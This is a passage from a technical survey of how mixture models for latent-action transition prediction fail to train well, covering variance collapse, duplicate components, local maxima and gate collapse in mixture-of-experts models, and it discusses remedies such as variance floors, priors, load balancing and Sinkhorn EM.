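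But "eventually" can require a lot of data. If d is ½ and losing the component lowers the log-likelihood by 0.02 nats per transition, it takes about 2,500 transitions for that loss to outweigh the spike's gain. If the loss is 0.0002 nats, it takes about 25 million. For a real data set, the precision of the measurements is a better guide to the floor than the theorem is. Theory for mixtures of experts may simply assume a floor. For example, the consistency proof in *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (Oh, Lachos and Seo, 2026) requires all the experts' scales to exceed a positive constant.

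However, a floor blurs deterministic transitions. When both cars are parked, the gap between them doesn't change, but with a floor of 0.05 metres, the model still assigns a probability of about one in three to a change of more than 0.05 metres. If a planner simulates 100 independent steps, the predicted gap drifts with a standard deviation of half a metre.

### Hathaway's bound on the ratio

Hathaway (1985), in *A Constrained Formulation of Maximum-Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions*, limits how much the components' variances can differ instead of how small they can be. In terms of standard deviations, the constraint is

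σₐ / σ_b ≥ c for every pair of components a and b,

with c between 0 and 1. The ratio of variances is then at least c². One component can't shrink to zero unless they all do. If there are more distinct observations than components, at least one observation then lies away from every mean, and its density falls towards zero much faster than the densities at the means rise. Tan, Chen and Zhang, in *Consistency of the Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Finite Normal Mixture Models*, state Hathaway's two results. A maximum exists whenever there are at least k + 1 distinct observations, and the estimate is consistent if the true distribution satisfies the constraint.

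Changing the units from metres to centimetres doesn't affect the constraint, and setting c to 1 forces all the variances to be equal. EM can enforce the constraint by keeping every variance between two limits whose ratio is at least c². *Estimation of clusterwise linear regression models with a shrinkage-like approach* (2016) describes such an algorithm by Ingrassia and Rocci. The algorithm never lowers the likelihood if its starting variances satisfy the constraint. The two limits are more restrictive than Hathaway's bound because the lower one also sets a minimum variance.

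The true model must satisfy the bound. Suppose that in one situation braking leaves the gap uncertain by 1 millimetre and keeping speed leaves it uncertain by half a metre. The true ratio is 0.002, so requiring a ratio of at least c = 0.01 rules out the correct model, and more data can't fix that. Tan and colleagues avoid this by letting c shrink as the data grow, and prove consistency for c = exp(−K(log n)²) with any positive K. For 100 observations and K = 2, c is about 10⁻¹⁹. That bound will rarely exclude the true model, but it also lets a component that shrinks onto one data point add roughly 40 nats to the log-likelihood. Tanaka extends the result to bounds as small as exp(−nᵈ) and shows that consistency fails if c shrinks faster than exp(−n).

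The ratio bound does not prevent collapse on constant pixels. These pixels have only one distinct value, so all the components can centre on it and shrink together while their ratios stay at 1. The components can collapse in the same way at every frame if the network fits every training outcome exactly. Preventing collapse in these cases requires an absolute floor or a penalty.

### Penalties and priors

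Chen and colleagues add a penalty to the total log-likelihood:

−A Σₐ (S/σₐ² + log σₐ²).

S is a typical variance, estimated from the data, and A sets the strength of the penalty. As σₐ goes to zero, the term S/σₐ² grows much faster than the log-likelihood can. Their consistency proof requires that the penalty at any fixed variance grow more slowly than n, so that it doesn't distort ordinary fits. When the variance is near zero, the penalty must outweigh the gain in log-likelihood from all the observations close to a component's mean. They show that for very small σ, large samples contain at most 4(log n)² such observations, and each adds at most log(1/σ) to the log-likelihood.

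The penalty changes only the variance update in EM:

σₐ² = (2AS + Σᵢ rᵢₐ(xᵢ − μₐ)²) / (Σᵢ rᵢₐ + 2A).

With 1,000 observations and A = 1/1,000, a component fully responsible for one observation gets a σ of about 4.5% of √S instead of zero. A component fully responsible for 300 identical outcomes gets a σ of about 0.26% of √S, so the penalty blurs a common deterministic transition much less than a rare one. But a variance head can produce a separate variance for every frame. If each variance gets the same penalty, every frame is like the single observation above, and letting A shrink as 1/n eventually removes the protection.

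The scale S matters a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a penalty that used the data's own spread performed almost exactly like ordinary maximum likelihood with the collapsed runs removed. When they instead used a penalty with a fixed scale and divided the data by ten before fitting, the fit overestimated the larger variance about 31-fold on average for 100 observations from two overlapping components. But estimating S from the data separately for each coordinate fails on constant pixels, where S is zero and the penalty no longer prevents the variance from vanishing. Those coordinates need a positive S chosen by hand, or the model can leave them out.

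In Bayesian terms, the penalty is an inverse-gamma prior on each variance, with its peak at S. The inverse-Wishart prior extends this to a full covariance matrix Σₐ in D dimensions. Its update is

Σₐ = (Ψ + Σᵢ rᵢₐ(xᵢ − μₐ)(xᵢ − μₐ)ᵀ) / (Σᵢ rᵢₐ + ν + D + 1),

where Ψ is a positive definite matrix and ν sets the strength of the prior. Adding Ψ keeps the covariance from becoming flat in any direction. However, a proper prior needs ν to exceed D − 1, so it counts as more than 2D observations. With 64 dimensions, that is more than 128, and a component responsible for 100 transitions takes over half of its covariance estimate from the prior. Diagonal covariances with a separate inverse-gamma prior on each variance avoid this, but they can't represent correlations between coordinates.

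Chen and colleagues' penalised estimate remains consistent even when the model has more components than the true mixture. In that case, though, only the mixture as a whole is guaranteed to converge, so surplus components can still duplicate others.

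## Duplicate and surplus components

If a driving model has three components but the drivers only do two things, the surplus component can get zero weight or copy one of the other two, and neither outcome lowers the likelihood. Zero weight is more dangerous for planning, because no data correct the idle component's prediction, so it can be anything. A planner that tries every action may choose the idle component and act on that prediction.

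### How duplicates slow estimation

The Fisher information measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around the true parameters. It is singular when some change in the parameters leaves the predicted distribution the same to first order. Moving the mean of a zero-weight component does not change the distribution at all. Moving the means of two equally weighted copies equal distances in opposite directions keeps their average the same and changes only the spread.

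Suppose the gap changes by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the model represents this change with two equally weighted components, each with σ fixed at 1 metre. Shifting both means a metres from the true mean in the same direction raises the expected loss by a²/2 nats per transition. Shifting them a metres in opposite directions raises it by only about a⁴/4. When a is 0.3, the first change adds one nat to the total expected loss over about 22 transitions, and the second does so over about 550.

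Data can rule out a split only once na⁴/4 reaches about one nat. The error in the duplicated means therefore shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types* (Ho and Nguyen, 2015) establishes n^(−1/4) as the optimal rate for a broad class of mixtures with surplus components.

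The problem is worse for Gaussians with free variances, because narrowing the components can compensate for separating their means. If the means are at ±a and each variance is 1 − a², the mixture has the right mean and variance, and the error first appears in the fourth moment. The loss per transition is then about a⁸/12 nats, so at a = 0.3 it takes roughly 175,000 transitions to add up to one nat. *Refined Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Finite Mixture Models* (Manole and Ho, 2022) gives matching convergence rates for the duplicated means, n^(−1/8) when two fitted components share a true one and n^(−1/12) when three do.

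Manole and Ho also show that with one surplus component, all but two of the fitted components still converge at about n^(−1/2), as does the total weight that the duplicates share. The blend converges at about that rate too, so the slowdown doesn't show up in the held-out likelihood. Convergence can be slow even with the right number of components. If a model has two components and the true ones move closer together as the data grow, the worst-case rate is n^(−1/6), even with known variances.

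*Convergence Rates for Gaussian Mixtures of Experts* (Ho, Yang and Jordan, 2019) extends the theory to experts whose predictions depend on an input x. With one surplus expert, all the parameter estimates converge at n^(−1/4) if each expert's mean is bx and its variance is constant. If the mean is a + bx, the intercept estimate slows to n^(−1/8) while the slope estimate stays at n^(−1/4). A difference between two copies' intercepts looks like extra variance, which the model can offset by narrowing both copies. A difference between their slopes adds variance in proportion to x², which changing a constant variance can't offset. If the variance can also include an x² term, the slope estimate slows to n^(−1/8) too. A variance head whose output can vary freely from frame to frame would presumably slow both estimates.

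These theorems assume a gate that ignores the input, whereas a transition model's gate depends on it. The consistency theorem by Oh and colleagues allows for this dependence, but it excludes duplicates by assuming that the number of experts is known and that no two have the same regression coefficients.

### Why training lingers near duplicates

Duplicates also slow down training when the true actions are distinct. Suppose the gap widens with probability ½ + Δ for driver X and ½ − Δ for driver Y. In the symmetric model used earlier, it widens with probability ½ ± s under the two actions, X and Y choose action 1 with probability ½ ± t, and the forecast for X is ½ + 2st. With equal data from both drivers, the expected log-likelihood ℓ has the derivatives

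∂ℓ/∂s = 2t(Δ − 2st) / (¼ − 4s²t²) and ∂ℓ/∂t = 2s(Δ − 2st) / (¼ − 4s²t²).

Both partial derivatives are zero at s = t = 0, where the components are identical and so are the policies. Near that point, they are approximately 8Δt and 8Δs. Gradient ascent therefore makes s + t grow exponentially at rate 8Δ and s − t shrink at the same rate.

EM behaves similarly. Near zero, the E-step gives component 1 a responsibility of about ½ + s + t when the gap widens for X, and the M-step then yields

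s′ ≈ s + 2Δt and t′ ≈ t + 2Δs.

Each iteration multiplies s + t by 1 + 2Δ. When Δ is 0.1, a tenfold increase takes about 13 iterations, or about 290 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01. When Δ is 0.01, it takes about 116 iterations, or 2,900 steps. The loss hardly changes during this time, so someone watching the training curve may think training has finished.

The slow start also affects where training ends. Since s − t shrinks while s + t grows, s and t are nearly equal by the time they are large enough to matter. For Δ = 0.1, training then stops near s = t = 0.22 whatever the true effects are, and the gap widens 72% of the time under one action and 28% under the other. Runs that all start from near-duplicates will therefore agree with each other even if they are wrong.

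When a component is surplus, the copies should come together, but this is also slow. Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, study two equally weighted components fitted to a single Gaussian. The loss rises quadratically when both means shift in the same direction, but only quartically when they move apart. With quartic growth, each halving of the distance takes gradient descent about four times as many steps as the previous halving.

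Their remedy is to alternate several ordinary gradient steps with one long Polyak step. The Polyak step size is the excess loss (the current loss minus the lowest attainable loss) divided by the squared gradient norm. On a pure quartic, each Polyak step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to the minimum. For recorded driving, however, the lowest attainable loss is unknown, so the step size can't be computed exactly.

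### Local maxima

Training can also stop at a solution whose likelihood is clearly below the best achievable. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) prove in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* that this can happen with three or more equally weighted Gaussians, even if they are far apart, their variances are known and the data are unlimited. In their construction, two true means lie fairly close together and the third is far away. One fitted component sits midway between the close pair, and the other two share the distant mean. Moving one of these two to the close pair would eventually raise the likelihood, but every small step that way lowers it. With suitable spacing of the true means, the gap from the best likelihood can be arbitrarily large.

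A driving model could likewise have one component that predicts the average of gentle and hard braking, and two others that both represent accelerating. Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, show that essentially all local maxima have this structure when the true components are equally common and far enough apart. Some fitted components cover several true ones, while elsewhere several fitted components share a single true one. The result holds even if the model has the wrong number of components. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) finds the same pattern in k-means clustering. A duplicate may therefore mean that a component is missing elsewhere, in which case deleting the duplicate would be a mistake.

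Two components can get stuck as well if training also has to learn their weights. *Comparing EM with GD in Mixture Models of Two Components* (2019) proves that some solutions in which one component has all the weight are local minima of the loss. Even where escape is possible, gradient descent can be slow. In one of the paper's experiments, a component's weight started at 0.0001. It grew exponentially under EM, but under gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 it grew only linearly and reached 0.0015 after 100 steps.

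### Better starting points

The usual defence is to train from several random starts and keep the run with the highest likelihood. If k equally common components are far apart and each starting mean is a randomly chosen outcome, the chance that every component gets exactly one starting mean is k!/kᵏ, which is 22% for three components and 0.04% for ten. Jin and colleagues construct mixtures for which EM fails from a random start with probability at least 1 − e^(−ck), for some positive constant c, so the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with k. Restarts also can't choose among parameter settings that fit the distribution exactly, because those settings have the same likelihood.

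Annealing instead changes the E-step by raising each product of weight and density to a power β before normalising the responsibilities, and gradually increasing β from a small value to 1. A small β lets every component learn from almost every transition, which smooths out many local maxima. But for drivers X and Y, each iteration now multiplies s + t by β(1 + 2Δ), so duplicates stay together until β exceeds 1/(1 + 2Δ), which is 0.83 when Δ is 0.1 and 0.98 when Δ is 0.01. Annealing therefore doesn't help separate similar drivers' actions. Raising β above 1 would separate the components faster, but it would also separate them if the drivers were identical.

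Split-and-merge methods can move a model out of the local maxima that Chen and Xi describe, which small steps can't do. They merge two components with nearly the same responsibilities, split another that fits its transitions badly, run EM again and keep the result if the likelihood has risen. This works best when a component covering two actions is visibly too wide. An unrestricted categorical component can match any blend of two actions, so only the differences between drivers can reveal that it covers both.

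Jin and colleagues recommend starting from moment-based estimates, which choose parameters so that the model's averages, variances and higher moments match the data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) review such methods in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* and report that they have strong guarantees but often need high-order moments and therefore a lot of data. For a transition model, a simpler start is to set each component to a different driver's observed outcome distribution. For X and Y, this fits exactly before training begins. But it also selects the solution in which each driver always takes the same action, and training cannot improve the likelihood by leaving it.

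Zhou and colleagues prove that surplus components can help. When the true Gaussians are far apart, gradient EM from a random start recovers all m of them if the model has on the order of m log m components. With ten equally common Gaussians, it takes about 29 random draws on average to hit every one, so a model with only ten starting means will usually miss some. At each iteration, the algorithm re-optimises the weights and takes a gradient step on the means.

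For a one-dimensional outcome and 30 fitted components, the required separation is √30 (about 5.5) standard deviations multiplied by a large constant. Gentle and hard braking are unlikely to differ that much. Someone also has to merge the duplicates before a planner can treat each component as a separate action. Neither this theorem nor those on local maxima cover a gate that depends on the frame and the driver.

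### Dirichlet priors on the weights

A Bayesian model can encourage surplus components to empty by putting a Dirichlet prior on the weights, with density proportional to Πₐ wₐ^(α−1). When α is below 1, the prior favours weights near zero. Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, find a threshold at α = d/2, where d is the number of free parameters in each component. As *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) restates their theorem, the expected weights of surplus components tend to zero if α is below d/2. If α is above d/2, two or more components tend to merge and keep substantial weights.

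The threshold follows from a rough comparison of prior probabilities. A surplus component can be undetectable in n transitions either because it is idle or because it duplicates another component. An idle component can have any values for its d parameters, but its weight must be below about n^(−1/2), which has a prior probability of order n^(−α/2). A duplicate can have any weight, but each of its d parameters must be within about n^(−1/4) of the original's, which has a prior probability of order n^(−d/4). Emptying is therefore more probable when α/2 is less than d/4.

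If each component predicts one number with a known variance, d is 1 and the threshold is ½. If each predicts the means of a 64-number summary of the next frame, d is 64 and the threshold is 32. A uniform prior on the weights (α = 1) should therefore cause surplus components to merge in the first model and to empty in the second. Neural-network components share millions of parameters, and it isn't clear what d would mean for them.

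The theorem applies as the amount of data goes to infinity. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) reports that in practice surplus components may still receive some observations, and that some fits contain several closely overlapping groups. It recommends stricter limits on α so that surplus components receive no observations.

Adding the same prior to EM has much less effect. If component a has a total responsibility of Nₐ, the update for its weight becomes

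wₐ = (Nₐ + α − 1) / (n + k(α − 1)).

However small α is, the prior subtracts less than one transition from each component's count, so it barely affects a duplicate responsible for 300 transitions. The emptying that Rousseau and Mengersen describe comes from averaging over the uncertain parameters, which a single best estimate does not do.

A large α has the opposite effect. Manole and Ho add log n times the sum of the log weights to the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to setting α = 1 + log n. This term keeps the weights away from zero, so any surplus component duplicates a true one.

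### Choosing k

One can also fit models with different k and compare them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts ½ log n from the log-likelihood for each free parameter. At a single observation with two outcomes, a model with one component has one free probability, and a model with two components and two drivers has four. On average, the larger model has the higher score after about 450 transitions when Δ is 0.1, and after about 85,000 when Δ is 0.01. BIC penalizes the larger model too heavily here, because its derivation assumes a nonsingular Fisher information, and the information is singular when four probabilities affect the forecasts only through two numbers. Ho and colleagues add that fitting a model for every candidate k takes a lot of computation.

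Other methods start with too many components and merge them. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via the Group-Sort-Fuse* (2020) adds a penalty that pulls neighbouring components together during fitting. *Dendrogram of mixing measures* (2024) merges them step by step after fitting, and recovers a convergence rate of n^(−1/2) even for Gaussians with free variances.

For transition models, the rank of P is a more direct indication. Schur notes that with diverse enough policies, the rank of P at an observation equals the number of distinct effects there. For drivers A, B and C, the rank is 2. When P is estimated from 100 transitions per driver, each entry has a standard error of up to 0.05, so the estimate will almost always have rank 3, and one has to judge whether its smallest singular value is larger than sampling error would produce. The rank also misses an action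 whose effect is an exact blend of two others, such as gentle braking if its outcome distribution lies exactly halfway between those of coasting and hard braking.

The number of distinct effects can change from one observation to the next. Suppose a driver can brake, coast or accelerate. At a standstill, braking and coasting have the same effect, so the rank can't exceed 2. If the driver brakes 50% of the time there, coasts 30% and accelerates 20%, Schur's method can recover the effect of accelerating, the shared effect of braking and coasting, and their combined share of 80%, but not how that 80% is split between them.

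The model still needs three components, because braking and coasting differ once the car is moving. A prior that empties components frame by frame could remove the braking or coasting component at a standstill, and a smooth gate might then give it too little weight at low speeds too. A penalty that pushes components apart at every frame, as a repulsive prior can, would create a false difference between braking and coasting in a parked car, and a planner would then rank one above the other for no reason.

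## Gates that stop using a component

Training can also make the gate stop using a component that the model needs. Under gradient descent, a component with little weight gets little responsibility, so it learns slowly, falls behind the others and loses more weight. In large language models, this is called routing collapse.

Suppose a gate gives two Gaussian components weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Each has a σ of 1 metre and predicts a change in the gap that is 1 metre too small. After one gradient step on their means with a learning rate of 0.1, the first component's error is 0.91 metres and the second's is 0.99. If the same outcome occurs again, the second component's responsibility is 0.093, which is less than its weight of 0.1, so the next step lowers its logit.

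EM avoids part of this loop. Its M-step divides by a component's total responsibility, so it refits a component with a weight of 0.001 as fully as one with a weight of 0.9.

### How fast a small weight recovers

Let x be the weight of one component in a gate that ignores its input. Let ρ be the component's density divided by the mixture's density, averaged over the data. The component's average responsibility is then ρx, and EM makes this the new weight:

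x′ = ρx.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with very small steps, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The component's logit rises at the rate ρx − x. If there are only two components, the other logit falls at the same rate, so

dx/dt = 2(ρ − 1)x²(1 − x).

One factor of x comes from the responsibility and the other from the softmax, whose output barely changes with the logit when the weight is close to zero.

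If ρ stays at 1.5, raising x from 0.001 to 0.1 takes 12 EM steps but about 995 units of gradient time, or 99,500 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 18 EM steps or about 10,000 units of gradient time. In practice ρ falls as x grows, because the component makes up more of the mixture. The other component also keeps learning, and if it learns to cover the same outcomes, ρ drops to 1 and the recovery stops.

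*Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024) explains the difference by showing that EM is a form of mirror descent. EM limits each step by how much the model's distribution changes, measured by KL divergence, whereas gradient descent limits how far the parameters move. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and small real data sets, EM converged faster than gradient descent and was more accurate. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent size, should offset some of the slowdown for parameters that belong to a single component.

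### Recovery among several experts

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, study the same slowdown with any number of experts. Their loss is the squared error of the experts' weighted average output, as in a language-model layer, instead of a mixture likelihood. But their law for the weight x of one expert holds for any gradient signal, so it also applies to the likelihood:

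dx/dt = x(1 − x)²Γ, with Γ = Λ + x(1 + Σ_b w_b²)Δ.

The w_b are the other experts' weights, rescaled to sum to one. Δ is the amount by which the loss gradient favours this expert over the weighted average of the others. Λ is the covariance between weight and loss gradient among the other experts. With two experts, Λ is zero and the law reduces to the x² law above.

With three or more components, Λ can matter more than Δ. When the heavier experts fit worse than the lighter ones, Λ is positive and the small weight grows exponentially. When the heavier experts fit better, a useful component can lose weight. Suppose three components have weights of about 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and their densities average 1.1, 0.77 and 1.5 times the mixture's (their values of ρ). The third component then loses almost 3% of its weight per unit of time, because the heaviest component's logit rises much faster than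 its own. One EM step would instead raise the third component's weight by half.

Xu and colleagues derive how long a weight takes to grow from ε to a fixed threshold. The time is proportional to log(1/ε) if Γ stays between two positive constants, and to ε^(−α) if Γ shrinks like x^α. For two experts with Δ fixed at 1, the time is about 1/(2ε).

They also prove that no weight converges to zero if the experts keep learning at any positive rate. The proof assumes that all inputs share one target and that each expert can output any vector. The error then decays exponentially, so the gradients shrink fast enough to keep the logits bounded. The final weight can still be tiny. For two experts that start with equal weights, an initial error of 1, an output matrix of norm 1 and the same learning rate as the gate, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.000006. If the experts learn slowly, the weights also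 spend a long time near the values they would approach with fixed experts. The theorem does not apply directly to transition models, whose outcomes are noisy and differ between frames.

Xu and colleagues then tested recovery in a six-layer Transformer with eight experts per layer, trained on news text without load balancing. They suppressed an expert in each of four layers, set its average routing probability to a chosen value and trained for another 1,024 steps. They counted an expert as recovered once its average probability was at least 0.05 at two successive checks. Experts recovered in 11% of cases when that probability started at 0.005, 23% at 0.01, 58% at 0.02 and 86% at 0.04.

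In paired runs, removing the difference between the router's gradients for the suppressed expert and for a heavily used one, on one class of text, increased the average recovery time by 44 steps from 796 (95% confidence interval 31 to 58), counting unrecovered experts as 1,024 steps. The share of experts that recovered fell from 44.5% to 35.9%. With a limit on each expert's load, the average recovery time increased by 59 steps (40 to 81). These results show that recovery depends on the gradient difference, but they do not test the power laws. An expert that starts lower also has to rise further to recover.

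### Penalties on average use

The commonest remedy is to add a penalty on uneven use. The load-balancing loss is

k Σₐ fₐuₐ,

where fₐ is the fraction of inputs that the gate sends to expert a and uₐ is the expert's average gate weight. With equal use, it equals 1. A transition model mixes all its components, so fₐ can simply be set to uₐ. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) instead penalises the squared distance between the average gate and equal weights, which amounts to the same thing up to constants.

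Training can also reward the usage entropy, or penalise small weights through their logarithms, as a Dirichlet prior with α above 1 does. The table shows how long each penalty takes to raise one of two weights from 0.001 to 0.1 when the penalty's coefficient λ is 0.01 and the likelihood favours neither component. The load-balancing gradient treats fₐ as fixed.

| Penalty | Formula | Gradient time |
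|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss | λk Σ fₐuₐ | 25,000 |
| Usage entropy | λ Σ uₐ log uₐ | 8,700 |
| Log weights | −(λ/k) Σ log uₐ | 490 |

All three are equally strong when the weights are almost equal. When a weight x is near zero, the first two have the same x² slowdown as the likelihood, though entropy improves on it by only a logarithmic factor. The derivative of the third grows like 1/x, which cancels one factor of x. The first two are therefore better at keeping a component in use than at reviving it.

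None of these penalties requires the gate to distinguish between drivers, since average use can be equal across policies that are all identical. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* adds an entropy term that rewards a decisive choice for each input. For drivers X and Y, such a term would favour the exact fit in which each driver always takes the same action and the two actions have similar effects. The balance penalty can't correct this, because average use is equal in all the symmetric fits.

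### Biases, capacity limits and fixed shares

Another method adds a bias bₐ to each expert's logit. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes it, the bias rises for underloaded experts and falls for overloaded ones. A simple version of the update is

bₐ ← bₐ + γ sign(n̄ − nₐ),

where nₐ is the number of inputs sent to expert a, n̄ is the average over experts and γ is a small step. The bias moves at a constant speed however small the weight is. With two components and γ = 0.001, it can raise a weight from 0.001 to 0.1 in about 2,400 steps.

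Xu and colleagues point out that a shared bias leaves the differences in log-odds between groups of inputs unchanged, so it doesn't directly make drivers' policies more alike. But language models use the bias only to select which experts to run, and leave it out of the output weights. A transition model that runs every component has no such selection step, so the bias would have to enter the gate itself, where the likelihood gradient can counteract it.

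A capacity limit lets each expert take at most C·n/k inputs, where n is the number of inputs, k is the number of experts, and C is a constant such as 1.25. Excess inputs skip the experts. In the Transformer runs by Xu and colleagues, this limit dropped about 35% of assignments. Stricter methods assign exactly n/k inputs to each expert, or let each expert pick the same number of inputs. The second approach is called expert-choice routing and is reviewed in *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025).

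For likelihood models, Mena, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2020), in *Sinkhorn EM*, fix the shares in the E-step. If component a is to have an average responsibility of αₐ, the responsibilities are

rᵢₐ = α̂ₐ p(o′ᵢ|oᵢ,a) / Σ_b α̂_b p(o′ᵢ|oᵢ,b),

with adjusted weights α̂ₐ that make (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢₐ = αₐ. Finding them is an entropic optimal transport problem: it matches outcomes to components at the lowest cost, subject to fixed totals and a term that keeps the matching soft. In the earlier example of driver B's four transitions, ordinary EM gave braking an average responsibility of 0.57. To keep it at 0.50, Sinkhorn EM lowers the adjusted weight on braking to 0.38. Braking's responsibility is then 0.81 for each widening, 0.29 for the hold and 0.09 for the closing.

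This constraint removes many of the local maxima in which two components share one true mean while a third covers two others. *On model-based clustering with entropic optimal transport* (Mena, 2026) proves this for well-separated Gaussians with equal weights and variances. At a stationary point, the fitted means must have the same sum as the true means. If the true means are 0, 2 and 10 metres, a fit at 1, 10 and 10 has a sum of 21 instead of 12, so training can't stop there.

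In Mena's simulations with ten or fewer components, EM did about as well as Sinkhorn EM after five starts. With more components, Sinkhorn EM did better, but it still sometimes got stuck, and its E-steps took substantially longer. The theory mostly assumes unlimited data, but *Statistical Rates for Entropic Optimal Transport in the Discrete to SubGaussian Regime* (2026) studies convergence from finite samples for two components.

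### When equal use is wrong

Suppose that drivers brake in only 2% of steps at some observation, and that the gap widens 70% of the time with braking and 10% without. The gap then widens in 11.2% of all steps. A model with equal average weights can match this exactly if its "braking" component is a blend of 4% braking and 96% keeping speed. That component predicts a widening gap only 12.4% of the time, so a planner would estimate almost no benefit from braking.

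Comparing drivers may not reveal the mistake. If one driver brakes 1% of the time and another 3%, the model can match both by giving the blended component, which brakes 4% of the time, weights of 25% and 75%. This fit fails only if some driver brakes more than 4% of the time.

Even where equal use lowers the likelihood, a balance penalty can outweigh that reduction. With shares of 2% and 98%, usage entropy is 0.595 nats below its maximum, so a coefficient of 0.01 adds 0.006 nats per transition to the true model's training loss. Distinguishing the drivers who brake 1% of the time from those who brake 3% of the time improves the log-likelihood by only about 0.0002 nats.

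Hard limits on how many transitions each component receives cause similar trouble. Out of 1,000 transitions, about 20 involve braking. An equal split would give the braking component 500 transitions, at least 480 of them without braking. With a capacity factor of 1.25, each component could take at most 625, so if one component handled all 980 transitions without braking, 355 of them would go unused.

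Sinkhorn EM allows unequal shares, but they must be known beforehand. A sample of cars that record pedal use could supply the 2%. If the shares are unknown, Mena's update learns them by lowering αₐ whenever α̂ₐ has to exceed it, relative to the other components. The update stops when no adjustment is needed, but the weights then satisfy the same condition as in ordinary EM, so the method no longer protects components from disuse. In simulations where the true shares were far from equal, Sinkhorn EM recovered the component means no better than EM or k-means.

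A small minimum share would be safer than equal shares. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, note that keeping experts in use only requires each to receive a meaningful gradient over the course of training. Language models need near-perfect balance for a different reason, to keep all their processors busy. In the braking example, a minimum share of 1% would keep the component in use without assigning it many other transitions.

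A balance penalty can also create duplicate components, which usage entropy does not detect. Suppose one of three components is idle and the others have shares of 2% and 98%. Copying the common component into the idle one and splitting its weight equally between them raises usage entropy from 0.10 to 0.78 nats without changing any forecast.

### Balance against specialisation

Experiments with language models show that the effect of a load-balancing loss depends heavily on the data over which it averages each expert's use. Training software often computes this loss separately for each micro-batch, the few sequences that one processor handles at a time. If a micro-batch contains only computer code, the loss pushes the gate to spread that code across all the experts.

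Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, computed expert use over the whole training batch instead. For a model with 3.4 billion parameters, this lowered test perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04 and raised the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 41.6 to 43.5. A random sample of the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, gave almost the same perplexity, so the improvement came mainly from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens. Experts clearly specialised by subject only when expert use was balanced over the whole batch.

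The same thing could happen if each batch for a transition model contained only one driver's recordings. Suppose drivers A, B and C brake 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With equal amounts of data from each, their combined usage entropy is only 0.002 nats below the maximum. The average of their separate entropies is 0.19 nats below it. A penalty on that larger shortfall would pull all three policies towards 50%.

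Falke and colleagues trained 98 small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts to check whether experts specialised by language. Which of four balancing methods they used mattered little once balance applied to enough text. Capacity limits that dropped tokens hindered specialisation. However, all eight languages had equal shares by design, so the experiment didn't include the conflict that a rare action creates. Across the 98 configurations, a combined score for balance and specialisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation loss on this data. For models trained on an ordinary mix of text, the correlation was only −0.28.

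When data is uneven, a model may need to use its experts unevenly. *Latent Prototype Routing* (2025) attributes the tension between balance and specialisation to some language patterns being common and others rare. *Long-Tailed Distribution-Aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports better results than its baselines after removing the balancing loss for image tokens and keeping it for language tokens. Removing the loss for all tokens is riskier. In *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025), a measure of overload on the busiest expert settled at 6.14 without a balancing loss and 2.48 with one. Adding two losses that encourage specialisation did not worsen the balance.

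### Letting components choose their data

Information Maximizing Curriculum, the method of Blessing and colleagues, aims to cover all the data instead of using all the components equally. Each component has its own curriculum, a set of weights on the training examples. The method maximises the components' average log-likelihood under their curricula, plus η times the entropy of the combined curriculum over all examples. Blessing and colleagues used it to predict robots' actions. For transitions, the curriculum weights would be

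cᵢₐ = p(o′ᵢ|oᵢ,a)^(1/η) q(a|i), followed by q(a|i) = cᵢₐ / Σ_b cᵢ_b.

The factor q(a|i) discourages components from fitting the same data. When one component's q is near 1 for a transition, the others' values are near 0, so they give that transition little weight. A smaller η makes each component more selective. If q is equal for two transitions and a component assigns them densities of 0.7 and 0.1, it weights them 7 to 1 when η is 1 and 49 to 1 when η is ½. The entropy term rewards covering a rare action's transitions, however few there are, so the action does not need an inflated share.

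In a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, with 50 components per model, the robot succeeded in 86% of runs with Blessing and colleagues' method, 68% with EM and 20% with a mixture density network trained by gradient descent. The network's successful routes also showed no variety (zero entropy). This is consistent with a collapsed gate, but they don't report how often each component was used. In a block-pushing task, their method succeeded more often than EM (52% against 46%) but showed less variety.

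Their components predicted a mean with a fixed variance, but with unrestricted categorical components, the same updates would sort transitions by outcome. Suppose there is equal data from drivers X and Y, and the gap initially widens 60% of the time under action 1 and 40% under action 2. With η = 1 and equal starting values of q, the probability of widening under action 1 rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 in successive rounds. It approaches 1 whatever the true effects are, and a larger η only slows this down. A gate fitted afterwards can still match both drivers exactly, with X choosing action 1 60% of the time and Y 40%. A planner would then predict that its choice of action completely determines whether the gap widens.

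## Predictors strong enough to ignore the latent action

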